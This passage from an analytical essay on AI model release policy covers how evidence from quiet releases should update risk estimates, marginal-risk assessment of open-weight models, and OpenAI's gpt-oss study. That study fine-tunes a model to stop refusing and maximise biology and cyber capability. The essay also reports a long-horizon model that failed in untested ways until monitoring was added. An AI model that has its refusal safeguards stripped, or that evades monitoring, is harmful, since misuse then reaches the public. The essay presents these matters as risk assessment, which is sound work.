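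An uneventful release tests an estimate of harm only if misuse would have shown up by now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence about AI's effects on society takes time to collect, while the models change quickly. In 2019, OpenAI kept its conclusion suitably narrow. It judged the threat from less skilled groups "not as immediate as we previously thought" but drew no such conclusion about governments or organised crime.

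A release can also be uneventful because precautions worked. If a hosted model does little harm, the model may be safe, or it may be dangerous but its developer blocks bad requests and bans abusers. Its record reflects both the model and these safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the developer published the weights. This matters less for GPT-2, because OpenAI's delay gave little protection once other groups could build copies.

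Little harm followed from GPT-2, but more has followed from its successors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that misuse has grown steeply, especially in cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, and that models with downloadable weights are implicated in many of the incidents. Anyone who defends today's release norms by pointing to a record of little harm has to specify which models and which harms they mean.

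### How far silence should lower an estimate

Suppose that before a release we think there is a 10 percent chance that the model enables serious misuse. A year later, nobody has reported any. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely we were to notice. If p is our starting estimate, and d is the chance that we would have noticed serious misuse by now if the model enabled it, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

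p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The formula assumes that a harmless model never sets off a false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 releases like this one enable serious misuse, and we have a 30 percent chance of noticing each, we hear about 30 of them. We hear nothing about the other 70 or the 900 harmless releases. Of these 970 silent releases, 70 are dangerous, so our estimate of the chance that a release is dangerous falls only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. With a 90 percent chance of noticing, just 10 of 910 silent releases are dangerous, and the estimate falls to about 1 percent.

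| Chance of noticing serious misuse | Estimate after silence, starting from 10 percent | Estimate after silence, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.2 percent | 41 percent |
| 60 percent | 4.3 percent | 29 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.1 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent |

Two people who initially put the risk at 10 and 50 percent can both reason correctly from the same uneventful release and still disagree about whether to release the next model.

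A 30 percent chance of noticing is less pessimistic than it may sound. Someone has to misuse the model within the period, someone else has to discover the misuse, and an investigator has to trace it to that model. If each step has a two-thirds chance of happening, the chance of all three is about 30 percent.

Waiting longer helps if each year brings a new, independent chance of discovering misuse. If that chance is 30 percent, five quiet years would reduce the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 1.8 percent. But the 30 percent could instead mean that three in ten dangerous models would attract careless criminals, whom we always catch within a year, while the other seven would attract only intelligence agencies, whom we never catch. The estimate would then fall to 7.2 percent after the first quiet year and stay there. OpenAI's monitoring of public forums in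 2019 was similarly ill-suited to detecting misuse by governments.

Better monitoring therefore makes each quiet year more informative. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, came to doubt many proposals for regulating AI, including licences for developers. But according to *GPT2 five years on*, which quotes his later reflections, he still stood by a recommendation in the original announcement that governments should track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

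Even a well-founded reduction in the estimated chance of serious misuse may not change the decision about release. A developer that will publish only if the chance is 5 percent or lower should still hold back if the estimate falls to 7 percent.

### Stronger models and rarer harms

A good result from one model is evidence about a stronger one only if the reason for that result still holds. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them, which is part of why it was hard to misuse at scale. Later developers removed that obstacle, so GPT-2's record does little to show that their models are safe.

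The same thing happened on a small scale within the GPT-2 family. OpenAI's first, simple detector could tell text by the smallest model, released in February, from human writing with 88 percent accuracy when the model's word choices were unrestricted. Accuracy fell to 74 percent for the full model, released in November, where guessing would give 50 percent. Anyone who judged the defences by the smallest model would have overestimated how well they worked against the full one.

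Evidence about one danger is also a poor guide to another. Propagandists and people who want to make a biological weapon need different skills and materials and face different defences, so a lack of disinformation incidents is almost no evidence about biological risk. Developers may also watch for the wrong harms. After two years of offering GPT-3 through its API, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A developer that looks only for the harms it expects is more likely to miss misuse than it thinks.

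Rare, very large harms are harder to judge, because a few quiet years are only weak evidence about them. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, seven years will pass without one 93 percent of the time. Suppose we start out thinking that this level of risk and a much lower one, a yearly chance of one in 10,000, are equally likely. After seven quiet years, we should still give the higher risk a 48 percent chance of being the true one. Even with a yearly chance of 10 percent, seven years would pass quietly nearly half the time. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the usual research standard, we would need about 300 quiet years in which the danger stayed the same. The danger changes, however, because models improve every few months.

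An uneventful history of releases can support a relaxed policy on fake reviews, where harm would be frequent and mostly small, but not on engineered pandemics. For harms like pandemics, developers have to rely mainly on what they can learn before an accident, for example from uplift studies and any near misses.

### When society has adapted

A developer can also have good grounds to relax when the model is exactly as capable as it feared. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They describe a chain that runs from developing a capability, through its spread and its use, to an initial harm and then the wider impact. Withholding a model acts on its spread. Adaptation acts on the later links in three ways:

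- Avoidance makes the misuse harder or more costly to attempt.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage when it does.

A criminal might use a model to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find (avoidance). It can train them to recognise phishing and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that any stolen files the criminal sells are less useful to the buyer (remedy). If enough companies do this, the same model does less harm than it would have a few years earlier.

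In Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models, the same capability can be above or below the risk threshold depending on how resilient society is at the time of release. They also argue that publishing weights can build resilience by letting defenders adapt the model to their needs. This lowers the overall risk only if defenders improve faster than attackers gain access to stronger models.

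One of the better arguments for staged release is that it gives people time to adapt, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend it for this reason. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to restrict a dangerous capability permanently would fail because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast, but that a delay is valuable if people use it. For instance, governments could help power companies improve their security or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

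The buffer may be too short for society to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers became widely understood. Toner accepts that some attacks may succeed before defences are ready. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but no experience with machines that escape their control.

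Computer security is the most encouraging precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recall that the internet made possible self-spreading worms that caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also think that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

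A developer that relaxes its standard because society has adapted should therefore be able to identify the adaptation. For machine-written text, it could cite a modest one, which is that platforms track how accounts behave. Solaiman and colleagues did not expect better text alone to defeat this tracking. Nobody has shown that the public also became better at judging what it reads.

Larger benefits than expected are another legitimate reason to accept a risk, because people lose more by waiting. But a benefit counts only if people would lose it under the more cautious option. For example, code completion is a good reason to give programmers access to a language model, but many of them can use a hosted model for it. To justify publishing the weights, a developer would have to show benefits that hosted access cannot provide, such as research that requires changing the model.

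### Judging a decision by its outcome

Whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 is a separate question from whether the model turned out to be harmless. An ex ante judgement assesses a decision by what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it, while an ex post judgement assesses it by how things turned out.

Most sensible precautions against unlikely harms will look unnecessary in retrospect. Suppose that delaying a model for nine months would lose 1 unit of benefit, that serious misuse would do 50 units of harm, and that the delay would prevent half of that harm. If the chance of misuse is 10 percent, the delay prevents 0.10 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 units of harm on average, which is more than the benefit lost. Yet nine times out of ten there would be no misuse to prevent, and the delay would afterwards look like a waste.

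People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In five studies, Baron and Hershey (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988) told students about decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, on medical treatment or gambles for money, and how they had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but a replication with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), confirmed that outcomes affect such ratings.

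Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once it has happened. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat the two as independent effects in *Looking back on the London Olympics*. Someone who says that anybody could have seen in 2019 that GPT-2 was harmless may be showing hindsight bias. It is outcome bias to think less of OpenAI's decision because nothing happened, even while admitting that nobody could have known.

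Outcome bias also makes careless decisions look better than they were. If a developer publishes a model without testing it and nobody comes to harm, the good result does not make the decision a good one. Colleagues who treat that result as proof of good judgement will be more willing to skip the tests next time.

None of this proves that OpenAI was right in 2019. Some critics made their case before anyone knew the outcome. EFF argued that even if the research was dangerous, withholding it for any length of time would not reduce the risk, which would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work and the public remained uninformed. In the calculation above, if copying is so easy that a delay prevents only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves 0.5 units on average, which no longer outweighs the harm of waiting. EFF underrated what OpenAI could do with the time, such as improving its detectors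 and letting partners study the larger models. A delay of some months was defensible because OpenAI was openly unsure about the danger and could always publish later, but the ease of copying made the case for delay much weaker than the talk of misuse suggested.

We can still judge forecasters by outcomes if there are enough outcomes to go on. If developers gave 30 separate warnings, each of a 10 percent chance of harm, and no harm ever followed, luck would be a poor explanation, because accurate warnings would produce that result only about 4 percent of the time. Clark has drawn a similar lesson from GPT-2. In a passage quoted by Willison, he wrote that the risks people forecast do tend to arrive eventually, but that the field has a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. The history of phishing since 2019 fits this description well. This poor record is a reason to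 be equally wary of precise predictions of harm and confident predictions that a model will be safe.

### The dispute over GPT-2 in March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI and a former employee who had worked on the GPT-2 release disagreed publicly about how to interpret it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive at a single moment. The company thought systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

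OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI practices what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system, studying how people use and misuse it, and improving its safeguards before releasing the next. On this view, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also gives society time to adapt and brings the benefits sooner.

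OpenAI qualified this by saying it expected that the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits, in which case it might test them in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users. It also said that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

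Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but rejected its account of the GPT-2 release. Nolan reported that Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. None of this, Brundage wrote, had depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his point that they valued it given the information available at the time.

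Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the passage made concerns look alarmist and implied that developers should act on them only with overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI justified the delay by naming ordinary misuses of a text generator, none of which depended on a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI's version has some basis, because the company said it was experimenting with norms the field would need later. But a developer would have reason to practice handling more dangerous models even if it expected them to arrive gradually.

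But Brundage's "100 percent" goes a little too far. In 2019 OpenAI held back its strongest model while it gathered evidence from weaker ones. Under iterative deployment, it usually releases a strong model with safeguards to gather that evidence. Hosted access explains part of the difference, because releasing a model to learn from it is less risky when the company can switch it off.

OpenAI's explanation would justify its change of view if its earlier caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap and it had good evidence that progress is continuous. The first condition looks doubtful, and experts disagreed about the second. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another,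 and he thought the company had not shown that its new standards were better than the old.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argued that there had already been several jumps, and suggested GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 as examples. He supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, though he thought OpenAI's motives were mainly commercial. He wrote that the fears about GPT-2 "look silly now, but that's hindsight", and that if capabilities grow exponentially, developers who wait for visible harm will respond too late. His post quotes an apparently earlier wording of OpenAI's passage, which described the caution as "disproportionate" instead of "outsized". If OpenAI made that change, it moved away from calling the caution of 2019 a mistake.

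The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI will cause human extinction, objected to learning by deployment altogether. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. The objection is sound for harms nobody would survive to learn from, but it has little bearing on spam or fake news.

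OpenAI later practiced iterative deployment more cautiously. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model that could work on open-ended problems for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience also supports releasing in stages, because OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model and it could still intervene. Mowshowitz had supported iterative deployment only on the condition that developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

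## Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

A developer may also relax its standard because people can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Withholding its own model would then prevent little harm, even if that model is as dangerous as the developer feared. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI used a simple version of this argument in 2019, when it noted that the full GPT-2's text was only slightly more credible than that of the smaller version it had already released.

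### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method. They define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. Researchers who don't specify what they are comparing the model with can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. The method has six steps:

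1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using the same models.
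6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

The researchers tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them easily and could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person. There were already victims, and many of the models could run on a phone.

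The 2024 estimate of marginal risk for security flaws relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Such estimates go out of date as models improve. By 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, so the 2024 estimate is no longer a safe guide.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They added that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but had not shown on their own whether open weights increase the risk. They also said that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and does not get developers to coordinate.

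### Marginal risk in US policy

The US government adopted the idea within months. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to report to the president on open weights. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
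- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future models and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition exists because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. But it also means that the risk from each release is no longer counted once the model is out. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, equally unsafe one. The three conditions alone, however, give a regulator no grounds to object, because the marginal risk of the second system would be about zero.

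NTIA found such risks hard to assess with the evidence available. It also noted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence and stay ready to respond to specific risks.

The federal government now asks less of open-weight developers than of closed ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported in August that new guidelines call for developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them voluntarily for government tests before release. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines. They were still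 unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unclear which models they cover.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the administration based the exemption on an estimate of marginal risk. One argument for the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so officials will often have already tested a closed model of similar ability. But the exemption applies however capable the open model is, and open releases are the only kind that nobody can undo.

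### Eight releases of 5 points each

Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk without it. If R(n) is the risk after n releases, and R(0) is the risk before any of them, the marginal risk of release n is:

R(n) − R(n − 1)

The second term, R(n − 1), already includes the risk added by all earlier releases. Suppose an attacker starts with a 10 percent chance of success, and a rule blocks any release that adds more than 6 percentage points. Eight developers then each publish a model that adds 5 points.

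| Release | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 15 percent | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 15 percent | 20 percent | 5 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 25 percent | 30 percent | 5 points | 20 points |
| 6 | 35 percent | 40 percent | 5 points | 30 points |
| 8 | 45 percent | 50 percent | 5 points | 40 points |

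All eight releases pass, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 10 to 50 percent. The eight marginal risks add up to R(8) − R(0), or 40 points, because the terms in between cancel out. Nobody compares that total with a limit, though the same rule would block a single model that added 40 points.

The marginal-risk rule limits how much risk each release can add but not the number of releases, so it becomes easier to pass as developers release models more often. Staged release also proceeds in small steps, but developers are meant to learn something from each step before taking the next, whereas the marginal-risk rule lets them take all eight steps without learning anything about the total risk.

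Measurement error makes the problem worse. If a test has a margin of error of 5 points or more, each of the eight developers can honestly report that it found no clear increase.

The example assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders cut the attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points in each of the seven intervals between releases, that chance would end at 29 percent instead of 50. Whether small steps add up to a serious danger therefore depends on how fast society adapts, and a developer can't find that out by comparing its model only with the previous one.

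### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI produced the most thorough published assessment of this kind before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) starts from a weakness in earlier assessments, in which developers usually tested how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests, even though anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

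The OpenAI team therefore acted as the attacker. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and they kept the resulting versions private. They assumed an expert adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

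OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuned gpt-oss reached the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and whether it went significantly beyond what other open-weight models could already do. To answer the first question, OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below High. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the others. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

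For the second comparison, the team used three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
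| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using unpublished procedures | Clearly better than all three |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The comparison probably overstated the added capability somewhat, because the team had not fine-tuned the other models, which could have done better too. On the other hand, the team judged risk by test scores alone, and acknowledged that a model could also add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune.

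The baseline for judging the marginal risk of gpt-oss changed before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. These two releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself had not become any safer.

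Comparing gpt-oss with other open models was only half of OpenAI's test. The other half was whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold, which is still measured against a 2021 baseline. If it had, the existence of Kimi K2 would not have changed that result.

Outsiders could not check how close gpt-oss came to the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It considered that OpenAI had carried out all the urgent ones except publishing clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR noted that o3 was already close to High, having beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so scoring below o3 left a smaller safety margin than it might seem.

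METR looked only at OpenAI's methods and did not assess whether the company should release the weights. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR made one substantial edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to an unpublished draft, and said its conclusions had not changed.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought it was right to combine an absolute limit with a relative one, provided that a bad result would have stopped the release. He doubted OpenAI's reading of the relative test because one chart showed a potentially substantial jump over other open models. OpenAI had made a smaller and cheaper model that was somewhat better than what was available, he wrote, and "that process can then repeat." But he thought the main downside was that other companies could use gpt-oss to reproduce some of OpenAI's training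 methods, a risk the study did not measure.

Others were more positive. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25 percent chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss had been High all along, but thought the release made the world safer on balance. Even Steven Adler, a critic of OpenAI's revised framework, credited the company for testing fine-tuned versions and disclosing which outside advice it had rejected.

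Wallace and colleagues wrote in the study that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single release standing out.

### Whether the comparison should move

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each developer can use the others' models to justify releasing its own. OpenAI cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when it released gpt-oss. The developers of those models could later cite gpt-oss when publishing something slightly stronger, and OpenAI could then cite their new models. Total risk could keep growing even if every developer was honest and careful and every comparison was true.

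A developer that underestimates a model's risk can withdraw the model if it is hosted, but not if its weights have been published. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker doesn't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a more capable group can do it once and share the result. A published model whose risk was underestimated therefore stays in R(n − 1) permanently and makes every later model look less dangerous by comparison.

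This argument is strongest for a model that goes beyond what is already public. If an equivalent model is already out, the irreversible step has largely been taken, so a second release changes much less. But developers seldom publish exact equivalents. Even a model with the same test scores may be cheaper to run. For example, gpt-oss was cheaper to run than the much larger Kimi K2.

Defenders of a moving comparison reply that if developers had to compare every new model with the tools of 2021, they would eventually have to withhold models weaker than those already on millions of computers. People would then lose the benefits of the withheld models without becoming any safer. For example, a hospital that can't send patients' data to an outside company may need a model it can run itself. NTIA favoured the marginal approach partly to avoid placing stricter rules on open models than on other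 systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

They also point out that restraint hurts a single developer and achieves little, because users and attackers can turn to a competitor. NTIA made the same point about countries: even if the United States restricted such models, the risks would persist unless other countries able to build them did the same. Mowshowitz accepted this argument in the case of gpt-oss. He thought that OpenAI's small addition to the risk made little difference if other developers were going to publish regardless, and that a rule against any increase would have to be a norm that everyone followed.

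These replies are sound as advice to one developer. In the example, each of the eight could have prevented only 5 of the 40 points by holding back. But the replies don't show that the 40 points are acceptable, and they assume that one developer's release has no effect on what the others do. DeepSeek's tiers contradict that assumption, because they shift when another company publishes a stronger model. A full estimate of marginal risk would have to include the later releases that a model makes easier to justify. None of the published assessments described here attempts this, and it would be hard because nobody knows what competitors would otherwise have done.

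### Fixed dates, cumulative limits and joint thresholds

The most direct solution is to compare every release with the same fixed date. OpenAI uses 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023 for its higher biological threshold. If the rule in the example capped the total increase at 20 points over the starting level, it would allow the first four releases and block the fifth, even though the fifth adds no more than each of the others did.

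A sensible version would hold the tools fixed but still take account of improved defences, as Tse and colleagues do. However, a developer could then assume better defences without showing that they exist.

A fixed date also makes uplift harder to measure as time passes. Researchers would need a comparison group limited to the tools of that year, but ordinary search engines and software have since changed. A developer also still has to show that its model is below the limit. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

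Another repair is a cumulative limit, which keeps the comparison with the latest models but adds up the increases. With exact measurements, this would give the same answer as comparing with a fixed date, since the steps add up to R(8) − R(0). In practice it would be less reliable, because developers who recorded each unclear 5-point increase as zero would have a total of zero after eight releases. It is therefore better to measure the total increase since the fixed date from time to time than to add up the steps.

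Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. This is weaker than a limit, since the framework does not specify how often to hold the review or how large an increase is too large. A developer reviewing its own models could also miss the risk its competitors have added.

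The same framework requires developers to suspend a release that crosses a fixed red line, such as a specified level of help with biological threats. But it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As closed models improve, stronger and stronger open models will qualify for the lighter checks, so only the red lines can stop the total risk from growing.

DeepSeek's policy is more exposed to this problem because, as reported, it requires evidence about the red lines only for models at the closed frontier. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could in principle place a slightly weaker but still dangerous model in its lowest tier. Testing every model against the red lines would close this gap.

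A developer that keeps to a fixed limit alone still faces the objection that it would lose customers to rivals that ignore the limit. Joint thresholds would answer this objection because rivals would have to keep to the limit too. They would also settle who may use what remains of a cumulative limit. Without such an agreement, the limit would reward whoever publishes fastest. With a total of 20 points, the first four developers in the example would leave nothing for the fifth.

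Developers are still some way from such an agreement. According to Tse and colleagues, a United Nations scientific panel called shared thresholds urgent in July 2026, but nobody had yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Zhang found that government bodies recognise that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. He also notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

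The frameworks of late 2026 are a starting point for a joint threshold, since both Z.ai and DeepSeek have accepted in writing that some open-weight models would be too dangerous to publish. For the threshold to work, the leading American and Chinese developers would have to agree on tests and a starting date, and let outsiders check the results. Otherwise, one company's release could trigger the clauses that let others adjust their requirements.

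## How a standard can slip without evidence

DeepSeek's tiers and OpenAI's clause about rivals both loosen a standard in writing, where outsiders can see it. A standard can also loosen without anyone deciding to change it, because people compare each new case with what they have recently got used to. In a shifting baseline, the point of comparison moves this way even though nobody has found evidence that the original reasons for the standard were wrong.

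### Shifting baselines in fisheries

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline syndrome in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of scientists takes as normal the fish stocks it finds at the start of its career, and measures later losses from there. Stocks have fallen further by the time the next generation starts work, so it measures from a lower level. A species can nearly disappear without any generation noticing more than part of the decline. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the sea between Denmark and Sweden.

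The idea is plausible but hard to prove. Papworth, Rist and colleagues set out what a proof would need in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what conditions used to be like, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget how things were. To show either, researchers must find that conditions changed and that the changes people perceive are consistent with the data. If older fishers remember bigger catches than younger ones do, but the records show no decline, the older fishers may be nostalgic. To show generational amnesia, researchers must also find that people's picture of the past differs with age or experience.

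Studies of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation have had mixed results. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found evidence for it, while noting that little evidence existed before. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found that people's experience had no significant effect on their estimates of current, maximum past or ideal bird numbers. It calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. When participants were asked which species most needed protection, their answers showed signs of generational amnesia for only one of six species. The claim that AI developers have a shifting baseline therefore needs evidence from AI.

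### Normalisation of deviance at NASA

People can also lower a standard they still remember. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called the process the normalisation of deviance.

On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back safely, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the fatal launch, engineers warned about the low temperatures but did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. The people with doubts had to prove the danger, and in 2025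 Miles Brundage accused OpenAI of setting up the same burden of proof.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why each decision made sense to the people who made it. Some warning signs were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and engineers took the repeating pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

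Two features of the organisation contributed to this. First, NASA had to meet its launch schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It stopped flights to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not take the time to fully study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second feature was what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Senior reviewers relied on the engineering groups for their information, so they mostly passed on the groups' conclusions. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its budget and could not run its own tests.

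In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and a few days after the accident the programme manager discounted it as a cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan stresses that everyone at the agency knew about both problems and their histories. Reminding them of those histories would therefore not have been enough, although it might help people whose baseline has shifted.

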